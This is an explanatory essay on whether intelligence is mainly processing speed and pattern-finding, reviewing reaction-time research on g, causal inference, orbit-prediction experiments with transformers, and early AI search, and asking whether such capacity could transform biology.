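# Is greater intelligence mainly faster data processing and pattern-finding, and could it transform biology?

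## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

According to a widespread view, more intelligent people and machines take in information faster and notice connections that others miss. Many who hold this view also hope that, with enough of this capacity, scientists could model living cells and bodies and cure most disease. According to Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking*, almost half of the nearly 52,000 Americans in a survey by the AI company Anthropic put curing cancer or Alzheimer's among their top hopes for AI. What intelligence consists of and what more of it would achieve in science are separate questions.

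Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, stated a strong version of the practical hope in his July 2026 column, *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*. He wrote that a new generation of drugs, soon to reach the market, came from brute-force analysis of massive datasets and owed little to elegant hypotheses. He expects later discoveries to come from "simple pattern recognition of new biological information at scale", without a human-like understanding of the science. He names none of the drugs, so his column is better read as a forecast than as evidence.

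The title of Albergotti's column borrows from Richard Sutton's essay on AI research, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation had been the most effective by a large margin, and that researchers who built in their own knowledge gained only in the short run. But an AI researcher can rerun a program as often as the computing budget allows, while a biologist can't repeat experiments on mice so freely. Much of Albergotti's column is about closing this gap. He describes instruments that measure thousands of proteins in the blood, robots that handle mice and slice tissue, and automated laboratories where AI models design an experiment, run it, read the result and design the next. So even his version of the claim depends on new measurements and many physical experiments, as well as on processing data.

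The idea is older than current AI systems. Chris Anderson (2008) claimed in *The End of Theory*, a *Wired* article, that the "data deluge" was making the scientific method obsolete.

### Four claims in one

The popular view bundles together four statements, each of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Intelligence is processing speed.
2. Intelligence is pattern-finding, meaning the detection of regularities or links in data, whether or not they reflect causes.
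3. More of either gives more intelligence, without limit.
4. That capacity would transform science, and biology in particular.

Albergotti commits himself only to the last of these. DNA sequencers have practically no intelligence, yet they changed biology. A machine could reason far better than any scientist and still have to wait three weeks for its cells to grow. Pattern-finding can mean finding patterns within a single dataset or connecting distant fields. Shirley Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, argues for the second kind. She writes that today's scientific models are mostly narrow, and that a "polymathic" model would combine many types of data with the knowledge of many disciplines.

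The words "without limit" have drawn the most criticism. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, including that intelligence can expand without limit and that it could then solve most of our problems. He rejected both, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, that those dimensions are finite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, found this unconvincing and called it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

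The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book that warns of superhuman AI, accepts Kelly's premise in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*. It agrees that intelligence isn't one quantity, that more hardware may not always produce more of it, and that capabilities can hit plateaus. But it points out that there is no reason those plateaus must be near the human level. Human intelligence has many limits too, and the gap between people and chimpanzees is still enormous. This seems right, so the claim about biology doesn't require “limitless” intelligence, only limits that are far enough above the human level.

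### Speed, throughput, capacity, method and data

"Faster" and "more powerful" can refer to several things. In an office of clerks who add up shop receipts, processing speed is how quickly one clerk completes one elementary operation, here a single addition. Throughput is how many additions all the clerks, working in parallel, complete in an hour. Hiring more clerks raises throughput but not speed, so it doesn't help with a calculation in which each step has to wait for the one before. Memory capacity is how many figures a clerk can keep at hand at once. Data are the receipts themselves. If half of them are missing, adding faster won't give the right total. Method is the procedure the clerks follow, or the form in which they write the numbers down.

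People confuse speed with throughput. Psychologists are asking about speed when they study whether quick reactions correlate with g, the general factor behind people's tendency to do well or badly across all mental tests. A company promoting its data centre is mostly talking about throughput.

Method can matter more than all the other factors, as adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 shows. Adding them one by one takes 999,999 additions. The formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations: one addition, one multiplication and one division. A fast machine that does a billion operations a second takes about a thousandth of a second to add the numbers one by one. A slow machine that does a million operations a second takes three millionths of a second with the formula, so it finishes more than 300 times sooner even though its hardware is 1,000 times slower.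 For the first billion numbers, the fast machine would take a full second, while the slow one would still take three millionths of a second.

The formula works because the numbers form a regular sequence. The first and last add up to 1,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and so on for 500,000 pairs. A million unrelated figures from shop receipts have no such regularity, so they all have to be added, and a faster machine finishes sooner. A better method can therefore replace speed only to the extent that a problem contains usable regularity. Albergotti in effect treats the body as being like the receipts, with no regularity that human minds can use.

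A fast enough machine might find the formula in the example by trying out candidates, so defenders of speed can fairly argue that speed could be a source of methods. But the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length, so the machine would also need a good method for choosing which ones to try.

### Predicting, explaining and intervening

A biologist who "understands" a cell might be able to predict an outcome in advance from what has been observed, explain what produces that outcome, or say what would happen if someone intervened to change something. Galit Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, noted that researchers commonly conflate explanation and prediction, and that in many disciplines they assume a model with high explanatory power will also predict well.

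The difference between predicting and intervening is the easiest to see. A rash may help a doctor recognize measles in a child, but covering the rash with make-up doesn't cure the disease. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into a three-level hierarchy. The lowest level concerns association, the middle one intervention, and the top one counterfactuals, or what would have happened had things been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives a medical example of each: what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, whether taking aspirin will stop my headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

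Pearl's central point is that statistical data alone can't answer a question from a higher level. For example, a shop can't tell from past sales figures alone what would happen if it doubled its price, because customers would react to the change. Observational data can sometimes suffice when combined with sound assumptions about what causes what, and data from experiments already contain interventions. What a pattern-finder can learn about biology therefore depends heavily on which data it works on. *Opinion and perspectives on artificial intelligence biology* likewise argues that compressing biological data well doesn't by itself reveal a mechanism, and that researchers need further evidence to establish causes, including perturbation experiments, in which they deliberately change something in a cell and observe what follows.

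People can also know what an intervention does without being able to explain it. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over about 70 years, but scientists still don't fully understand how it works, according to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*.

A model can also predict accurately without having learned the law that explains what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in unfamiliar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product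 of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance altogether. For a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to method. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. In a simplified test, cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the network's internal map of space, while widening the network barely helped and adding data brought diminishing returns. The researchers then used plain coordinates, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could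 use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit, an ellipse, almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) but the Newtonian force only roughly (about 0.9). With two positions, it encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999).

The result can support either side, because the network with the longer memory also predicted better. The ellipses are the better choice for anyone who only wants to know where a planet will be. Liu and his colleagues also knew which law they were looking for, and their network never produced a written statement of it.

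Whether the missing explanation matters depends on what one wants to do next. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that when Newton's theory displaced Earth-centred astronomy, predictions of planetary positions barely improved, but scientists gained one law that also covered falling apples and the tides. The essay also acknowledges that the public pays for science because of its benefits, and would probably accept drugs that work even if no theory explains why.

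### Why cells and bodies are hard to predict

Living things pose several difficulties that planets mostly don't. They have many interacting parts. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the effect of switching one off can depend on what the others are doing. Living things also have many feedback loops. When a person eats less, the body burns less energy, so weight falls more slowly than a simple calorie count suggests. When a drug blocks one growth signal in a tumour, another may take over. Individuals differ in their genes, age, diet, past infections and other medicines, so a treatment that helps on average may do nothing for a particular patient.

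In *The new era of predictive biology*, the biologist Jacob Kimmel (2026) estimates that testing every pair of genes in one simple cell line would take around 10<sup>8</sup> experiments. Testing every possible stretch of DNA 100 letters long, for instance to find the one that most strongly boosts a gene's activity, would take around 10<sup>60</sup>, since each position can hold any of four letters. Robots might one day complete the first set of experiments, but no laboratory will ever be fast enough to complete the second, which rules out literal brute force.

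Kimmel makes the claim more carefully than Albergotti does. He would test thousands of random DNA sequences, train a model to predict activity from sequence, and use the model to search all possible sequences, including those far from any that biologists already know. He goes further and says that to predict a system's future state is to understand it. Whether he is right about that hardly matters for the DNA example, since a laboratory can make the sequences the model ranks highest and see whether they work. His models also learn from experiments and predict their results, so they are meant to capture the effects of interventions and not merely associations.

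Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026), in *The power of theory in the life sciences*, argue that prediction is not the same as understanding. They say even the largest cell atlases cover a small fraction of possible cell states, so what a model learns depends heavily on its builders' assumptions. A model can also predict a cell's response correctly from regularities that don't reflect the real mechanism. They think theory is useful because it rules out possibilities before anyone runs an experiment, though they accept that committing to a theory early can blind researchers to surprises. The orbit experiments support their view when a model has to answer a new kind of question, but Kimmel's position is stronger when the question stays the same and a test is cheap.

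### What would count as transformative

"Transform" needs a numerical threshold, because otherwise almost any useful advance could qualify. A reasonable one is roughly ten times the current rate of major discoveries or effective treatments, sustained for years. In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast a speed-up of about that size for biology. At that rate, five years would bring fifty years' worth of progress. Twice as many good new treatments each year would be a huge gain for patients but would still fall well short of the threshold.

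The standard counts only treatments that work in patients and discoveries that hold up when others test them. Published papers, predicted protein structures and candidate molecules don't qualify, because any of them can increase tenfold while the number of working treatments stays flat. A new class of molecule whose use is unknown doesn't qualify either. For example, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that around 950 AI agents found such a system by searching a massive DNA database, and that the company's experts don't know what it does. The requirement that the pace last for years excludes a method that clears a backlog of easy problems and then slows down. What counts as "major" is a matter of judgement, so treatments are a firmer measure than discoveries, because regulators keep a record of what they approve.

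## Tests since the 1880s of whether cleverer people are faster

The popular view combines four claims, and psychologists have been testing the first, that intelligence is processing speed, for the longest. In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton measured people's bodies, senses and reaction times because he thought performance on simple tasks might predict more complex abilities and success in life. His student, the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, called in 1890 for the widespread use of a set of such measures, which he named "mental tests". Both men included reaction time, but neither seems to have given it special importance, according to *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023), a review that argues for a rival explanation.

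In 1894 a psychologist named Gilbert tested more than 1,100 children aged 6 to 17 and asked their teachers which were bright, average or dull. Among children of the same age, the bright ones reacted fastest and the dull ones slowest.

In 1901, Cattell's student Clark Wissler compared the mental test results of undergraduates at Columbia University with their grades. Grades in different subjects correlated with one another, but the mental tests correlated with neither the grades nor one another. The failure discredited the approach for decades, and Cattell moved on to other interests.

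Wissler's design gave him little chance of finding a link. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of people's differences on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Suppose that simple reaction time and intelligence correlate at −0.22 in the whole population, as a large review later found. (The correlation is negative because people with shorter reaction times tend to score higher.) If intelligence varied only half as much among Columbia students, the expected correlation among them would be about −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the differences. Grades also depend on diligence, so the correlation between reaction time and grades would be weaker still. Wissler's result therefore counted against a strong link between speed and ability, but it could hardly have ruled out a modest one.

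### What g is

Reaction time fell out of favour, while longer tests of reasoning and knowledge better predicted school performance. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had proposed the general factor, g, in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others.

If three tests correlate with g at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and nothing else links them, the first two should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the first and third at 0.48, and the second and third at 0.42. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations between tests to the g that would best reproduce them. Real tests also form clusters, such as verbal and spatial ones, so most psychologists now use a hierarchy with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. One of the broad abilities is fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying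 on acquired knowledge, which correlates very strongly with g.

None of this shows what g reflects. It could be one property of the brain, such as speed, but the same correlations would also appear if each test drew on several mental processes and the tests shared many of them. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway defend a theory of the second kind, in which g summarizes overlapping processes and doesn't itself cause anything. To support a speed theory of intelligence, researchers therefore have to show that speed is what the tests have in common, not just that it correlates with g.

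### Hick's law and Jensen's theory

Reaction time came back in the 1950s, when psychologists began to describe the mind as a processor of information. In 1952 William Hick arranged ten lights in a circle, gave each its own button, and asked people to press the matching button when a light came on. The more lights he used, the longer people took, but the increase followed the logarithm of the number of lights:

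reaction time = k + b × log<sub>2</sub>(n)

Here n is the number of possible lights, k is the reaction time when there is no choice to make, and b is the extra time per bit. A bit is the amount of information that halves a person's uncertainty. If k is 200 milliseconds and b is 150, each doubling of the number of lights adds 150 milliseconds, so a person needs 200 milliseconds with one light, 350 with two, 500 with four and 650 with eight.

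Hick's law suggested a reason for Wissler's failure. Reacting to a single light involves no uncertainty, so there is no information to process. The slope b, however, might measure how fast a person processes information. In 1964 Roth tested this on 58 people and found that intelligence scores correlated with the slopes, at −0.39, but not with raw reaction times.

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen refined the apparatus. His participants held down a home key until a light came on, then moved a hand to the correct button. Jensen counted the time until they released the home key as decision time and the rest as movement time. In young adults, only decision time correlated with intelligence. Jensen took this as evidence that speed underlies g, since the task seemed too easy for knowledge or strategy to matter.

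In 1996 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse described two ways speed could have this effect. A slow person may run out of time on a test, or may lose the result of an early step in a problem before a later step needs it. The second mechanism would make slow people worse at hard problems even with unlimited time. Both mechanisms depend on everyone using the same mental procedure at different speeds. In the example of the clerks and their receipts, Jensen's theory would have all the clerks use the same method and differ only in how fast they work.

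In many later studies, the slope predicted intelligence no better than plain reaction time did, and researchers mostly went back to using plain reaction times. *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlations with g ranged from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 for a choice among eight options. Squaring these correlations shows that reaction time accounts for about 5% to 16% of the variance in g. At least 84% is unexplained, although part of that is measurement error.

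Many of the studies in such reviews recruited students or volunteers. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) used a sample closer to the general population, with 2,196 people from the Glasgow area aged about 30, 50 or 69. Simple reaction time correlated with intelligence at −0.27, −0.30 and −0.32 in the three age groups, and four-choice reaction time at −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53. The largest correlation means that the two measures share 28% of their variance. Pooling the groups strengthened the four-choice correlation to −0.58, because older people are both slower and lower-scoring. Studies that mix ages can therefore exaggerate the link.

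In the Glasgow data, the relationship between simple reaction time and intelligence was steeper among people with low scores and flatter among those with high scores, and few people averaged much below 200 milliseconds. Very slow reactions are a better sign of low ability than very fast ones are of high ability, which fits poorly with the idea that ever more speed brings ever more intelligence. Part of the correlation may also come from the intelligence test's time limit. The test allowed ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each, and a quick person gets further on such a test. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* notes that many studies in the field use time-limited tests.

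Inspection time tests measure speed without requiring a fast response. A screen briefly shows two lines of clearly different lengths, then covers them with another image, and the participant can take as long as they like to say which was longer. The score is the shortest display time at which the participant still answers reliably. People with higher IQs tend to need less time, and the correlation is about 0.5 in size. Inspection time therefore accounts for about 25% of the variation in IQ, which is remarkable for a single task that almost anyone can do perfectly when the lines stay on the screen.

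### Separating quick thinking from quick guessing

Someone can react quickly because they take in evidence quickly or because they are willing to guess. The diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, separates these two causes. It treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts on average towards the boundary for the correct answer. When it reaches a boundary, the person gives that boundary's answer.

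The model describes a person with three main numbers. The drift rate, v, is how fast evidence accumulates. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, since a wider gap means that the person waits for more evidence. The non-decision time, t<sub>0</sub>, covers everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and moving the finger. In the simplest version, with the noise scaled to 1, the proportion of correct answers is

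P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−av</sup>)

and the mean decision time is

T = (a / 2v) × (2P − 1).

The mean reaction time is T + t<sub>0</sub>. The first part of the formula for T is the time the total would take, without noise, to cover half the gap, a/2, at speed v. The second part corrects for noise, which sometimes carries the total to a boundary early. Four imaginary people, all with a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds, show how the numbers interact.

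| Person | Drift rate v | Caution a | Correct answers | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 95.3% | 0.64 s |
| B | 3 | 1.5 | 98.9% | 0.54 s |
| C | 2 | 1.0 | 88.1% | 0.49 s |
| D | 2 | 2.25 | 98.9% | 0.85 s |

C has the shortest reaction time of the four because C settles for less evidence before answering. C takes in evidence no faster than A and a third more slowly than B. D matches B's accuracy by being careful, which adds 0.31 seconds to each answer. Researchers run the calculation in reverse, estimating v, a and t<sub>0</sub> from a person's reaction times and errors.

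Once they do so, the link between speed and intelligence remains. Drift rates correlate with cognitive ability at about 0.5, according to a 2020 review by Veronika Lerche and others that Mashburn and his colleagues cite. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2019) noted in *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* that there is no consistent evidence that more intelligent people are less cautious or have shorter non-decision times. This is the best evidence for the speed theory, because it removes the suspicion that more intelligent people just guess sooner or move their fingers faster.

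The model doesn't explain why some people have higher drift rates. It would fit just as well if the cause were better concentration, a more suitable way of encoding the stimulus or faster nerve cells. When Lerche's team separated a general drift rate from one specific to more complex tasks, the general one correlated with intelligence at 0.45 and the complex one at 0.68. These results count against the idea that intelligence is just the speed of elementary operations, because the simplest tasks should then be the purest measure of it.

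### Attention as the rival explanation

Randall Engle and others argue that the crucial ability is executive attention, the ability to keep one's mind on a goal and ignore distractions. They connect it to working memory, the small store of information a person keeps active while working on something. A 1990 study of four samples of US Air Force recruits by Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal supports this view. Reasoning ability correlated with working memory capacity at 0.80 to 0.88, but with processing speed at only 0.25 to 0.42.

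But working memory and reasoning correlate more strongly when reasoning tests allow less time, so the same test can measure somewhat different things depending on its time limit. Adam Chuderski found in 2013 that the correlation was 0.62 when people had an hour for each reasoning test, 0.83 under the standard limits, and 1.00 when he halved the standard time. He suggested that people in a hurry can rely only on their working memory, while those with plenty of time can also use other skills.

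Direct comparisons of speed and attention as predictors of intelligence have produced opposite results. In 2002 Conway and his colleagues found that the attention component of working memory predicted fluid intelligence well, but processing speed didn't predict it. In 2019 Gidon Frischkorn and others found that speed correlated moderately with intelligence, while measures of executive functions, the mental abilities that control attention, hardly did.

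Much of the disagreement is about measurement. Researchers often measure attention by subtracting one reaction time from another. In one task, a person says which way an arrow points, both when the arrows around it point the other way and when neutral dashes surround it. The difference in reaction time is meant to isolate the ability to ignore distractions. But people who are slow in one condition are slow in the other too, so subtracting removes most of the differences between people and leaves a lot of noise. Such a noisy measure can't correlate strongly with intelligence or anything else. Frischkorn's team used a statistical model instead of plain subtraction, but Mashburn and his colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because so little variation is left to analyse.

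Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2024) tried to get around the difficulty in *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake*. They used drift rates from three kinds of task, which required people to switch between rules, update what they held in memory, or block out distractions. They controlled for drift rates in three separate elementary tasks that make minimal demands on attention, rather than subtracting an easy condition of the same task. They concluded that the executive tasks have only speed of information uptake in common. If they are right, proponents of the attention theory have been describing speed under another name.

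The attention camp replies that the elementary tasks also require attention. In 2017 Anna-Lena Schubert and others recorded brain activity while people did three standard speed tasks. More intelligent people's advantage was concentrated in the later stages of the response, whereas a generally faster brain should have made every stage earlier. The advantage was especially clear in a signal that psychologists associate with attention and working memory, whose timing correlated with general intelligence at −0.78. If the tasks do require attention, controlling for performance on them would remove attention along with speed, and Löffler's result would follow from either theory.

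In 1990 Gerald Larson and David Alderton sorted each person's reaction times from fastest to slowest and found that the slowest predicted intelligence best. This seemed to show that attention mattered more than raw speed, which should have made the fastest times the best predictor. Everyone is slow when their mind wanders, and some people's minds wander more often. The pattern held up in a 2019 meta-analysis. However, Ratcliff and his colleagues had shown in simulations that low drift rates alone produce the same pattern, since slow accumulation of evidence leads to occasional very long decisions. Löffler and others then reported in 2022 that the pattern disappeared once they took account of several signs of wandering attention, including people's own reports. Both results can be right if lapses of attention are one cause of low drift rates.

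Both camps therefore accept that high scorers take in information faster on simple tasks. They disagree about whether this speed is basic or a by-product of keeping one's attention on the task. Mashburn and his colleagues take the second view, and the brain recordings give them some support, but no measure yet separates attention from speed.

### Hard problems, nicotine patches and growing up

Simple tasks may not show what intelligent people do differently. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed 1,176 young adults who had taken an untimed reasoning test of 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles. People with higher g were faster in separate speed tests, as expected, but took longer on the reasoning test. This could have been because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so only good solvers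 reach the hard puzzles. The researchers therefore compared times for correct answers on each puzzle. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen.

The team's explanation is that a hard puzzle consists of smaller ones, and a good solver has to hold off on a conclusion until the parts are solved. They also built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. In the models, decision circuits that received more synchronized input from the rest of the brain made slower decisions and fewer mistakes, which resembles greater caution in the diffusion model. The models show that such a mechanism could work, but not that real brains use it.

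A weakness of the behavioural result is that lucky guesses count as correct answers. On hard puzzles, weaker solvers may get a larger share of their correct answers by giving up early and guessing, which would make them look fast. The result is still evidence against equating intelligence with speed. High scorers may well carry out each mental step faster but take longer overall because they take more steps, in which case how they use the time matters as much as their speed.

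All of this evidence is correlational. If speed is the cause, making people faster should also raise their scores. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues tested this in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018). They gave volunteers a nicotine patch in one session and a placebo patch in another, a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which patch was which. Before and after each patch, the volunteers did a memory task that measured speed and a reasoning test. Nicotine sped up their responses on the memory task and made two of the brain signals that follow a stimulus arrive earlier, but it did not detectably change their reasoning scores.

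The experiment is the most direct test of the speed theory so far, but a null result from a small increase in speed is hard to interpret. If the patch made people faster by a third of a standard deviation, and speed causes all of a correlation of 0.4 with intelligence, scores would rise by 0.13 standard deviations, or two IQ points. A small or even medium-sized experiment could easily miss that. An hour or two of extra speed also can't show how years of it would affect learning. The result rules out a large, immediate benefit, but a modest or slow one remains possible.

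Other experiments support the same conclusion as the nicotine study. In 2020 Michael Kofler and others gave people more to hold in working memory, and their drift rates fell. When the researchers instead slowed drift rates by making pictures harder to interpret, working memory hardly suffered. Fox and colleagues (2009) asked people to repeat a spoken text while doing the inspection time task, and to give the text priority. Inspection times got worse, and people with higher reasoning scores now did worse than others, the reverse of the usual correlation. Perhaps they were better at keeping their minds on the text. This shouldn't happen if inspection time is a pure measure of brain speed, but the study had fewer than 40 participants and needs repeating. Training studies have also failed so far to support the speed theory, since practice at speeded tasks doesn't improve other abilities.

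The psychologist Mike Anderson (2017), in *Binet's Error*, argues that processing speed explains why people of the same age differ in intelligence, while improvements in executive functions, or mental control, explain why children become more capable as they grow. In his theory, slow processing limits how complex a mental program a person can run, and processing speed stays the same throughout childhood. This contradicts Alfred Binet, who invented the intelligence test and assumed that a bright seven-year-old and an average nine-year-old with the same score have the same kind of mind.

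Children react faster as they get older, which seems to contradict the theory. Anderson replies that reaction tasks also involve choosing a response, and that children improve at this choice. When he and his colleagues compared seven- and eleven-year-olds on two versions of a task, the older children appeared faster only on the version with a difficult choice of response. He also reports that inspection time in children is more closely related to IQ, and reaction time to mental age. The evidence for the theory is limited, though, and he concedes that no task measures speed or mental control alone.

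The same problem arises in old age. People slow down as their reasoning declines, and a meta-analysis of 91 studies estimated that 71 to 79% of the age-related differences in cognitive abilities overlap with differences in speed. Slowing might cause the decline, or a deteriorating brain might cause both. Schubert's 2019 study of 223 adults aged 18 to 61 suggests that the relevant slowing is in non-decision time and in the later brain signals, and her team thinks the decline has several causes. If Anderson is even partly right, a correlation between speed and ability in one setting, such as among 30-year-olds, is weak evidence about what would raise ability in another.

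### Capacity across species and the rate of human behaviour

Differences between people are small compared with those between people and other animals, and the two may have different causes. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that human intelligence came from growth in the general capacity to hold and process information, rather than from one new faculty that led to the rest. Other primates have versions of many human abilities, including a sense of number, memory for sequences and some understanding of others. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that abilities such as language and mathematics became possible once this capacity was large enough. For example, an animal that can keep track of only two things can't use a rule that refers to five at once.

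The theory would support much of the popular view, because it implies that more of the same ingredient is enough to produce something new. But that ingredient is capacity, which can grow without elementary operations becoming any faster.

Researchers who study culture reply that this view credits individual brains with what people learn from one another. Joseph Henrich points to well-equipped European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations, because the explorers did not know how to find and prepare food there. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantities and causes. The children did much better on social problems, including learning a solution by watching someone else.

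The two explanations are largely compatible. Copying a recipe with twenty steps takes memory, so culture may depend on capacity, and a two-year-old's brain is far from fully developed. But if adults are capable mostly because of knowledge that earlier generations tested and passed on, a larger brain on its own would achieve much less than the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests.

Human capacity doesn't show up as a high rate of output. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Other demanding activities give similar figures, as does the Hick's law example above, where 150 milliseconds per bit corresponds to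 about seven bits a second. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so by this measure almost everything that reaches the eyes and ears has no effect on what a person does.

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the estimate covers deliberate choices but ignores the continuous, mostly unconscious control of the body. Someone who walks over rough ground while talking adjusts dozens of muscles from moment to moment, and the typist's fingers do much more than select letters. The figure is therefore better read as a rate for deliberate behaviour than as the speed of the brain.

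Even for deliberate behaviour, the rate in bits per second does not measure the quality of the choices. Choosing among 32 legal moves in a chess position counts as five bits for both a beginner and a grandmaster. If both take the same time, their rates are equal, but the grandmaster, who recognizes thousands of patterns from earlier games, picks a much better move.

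## Search by faster machines since 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that the parts of early computers most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than real ones. He thought that a machine would probably need no extra speed to pass as a person in a typed conversation, and that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He guessed that the machine would need up to a billion binary digits of storage. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his pace sixty people would need fifty years to fill it. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it the rest.

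### Solving problems by search

Most early AI programs relied on search, which means generating possible answers or moves and testing them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, set out the idea in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). In their account, a problem consists of a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. To solve 7x + 3 = 4x + 15, a program could try one number after another until both sides were equal. A better generator compares the equation with the target form, "x = a number", and removes the differences. It subtracts 4x from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 3, and reaches x = 4 without trying any wrong numbers.

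If each step offers B choices and a solution takes D steps, there are B<sup>D</sup> possible sequences. With ten choices per step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps but a trillion of twelve. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Researchers tried to limit it with rules of thumb, called heuristics, such as generating only plausible moves or continuing from the position that looks closest to the goal. In most problems, these rules only delay the explosion.

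Newell and Simon pointed out that such rules, like the formula for adding whole numbers, work only where a problem has some regularity. Sometimes the regularity shows only when someone looks at the problem differently. For example, a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover them. A program could try every arrangement, but that would take enormously long. The missing corners are the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence.

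### What a thousandfold increase in speed buys

Chess programs follow a scheme that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program searches through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on up to some limit. It scores each final position, for instance by counting the pieces, and works backwards, assuming that both players always choose the move that is best for them.

A typical position offers 30 to 35 legal moves. With 35, looking d moves ahead leads to 35<sup>d</sup> positions, where a move means a move by one player. A computer that can examine N positions in the time allowed therefore reaches a depth of

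d = log N / log 35.

Making the computer 1,000 times faster lets the program search about 1.9 moves further ahead (log 1,000 / log 35), or roughly one more move by each side.

Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains alpha-beta pruning, the standard technique for reducing the number of positions a program must examine. One good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. If the opponent can take the queen, the program can reject the move without examining the other 34 replies. When the program examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about twice the square root of the full number of positions, so it can search roughly twice as far ahead. A thousandfold increase in speed then adds about 3.9 moves. If it examines the worst moves first, pruning saves nothing, so the technique works well only when the program can guess which moves are strong.

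The table gives the number of positions at the final depth, and the time a machine would need at 200 million positions a second.

| Moves ahead | Without pruning | Time | With ideal pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 0.008 seconds | 2,449 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours | 3 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 535 years | 3.7 billion | 18 seconds |

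Programs also improved by choosing better points at which to stop searching. A program that stops just after its queen has taken a pawn will score itself as ahead, even if the opponent can take the queen next. Programs therefore follow captures beyond the normal limit until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this made a program as strong as one that looked four moves further ahead. Following captures multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, whereas looking four moves further multiplies it by up to a thousand, so this change improved play as much as a computer hundreds of times faster would have.

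### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion of AI research. In his survey, the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he singled out researchers' failure to recognize the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In automatic theorem proving, for example, the explosion quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

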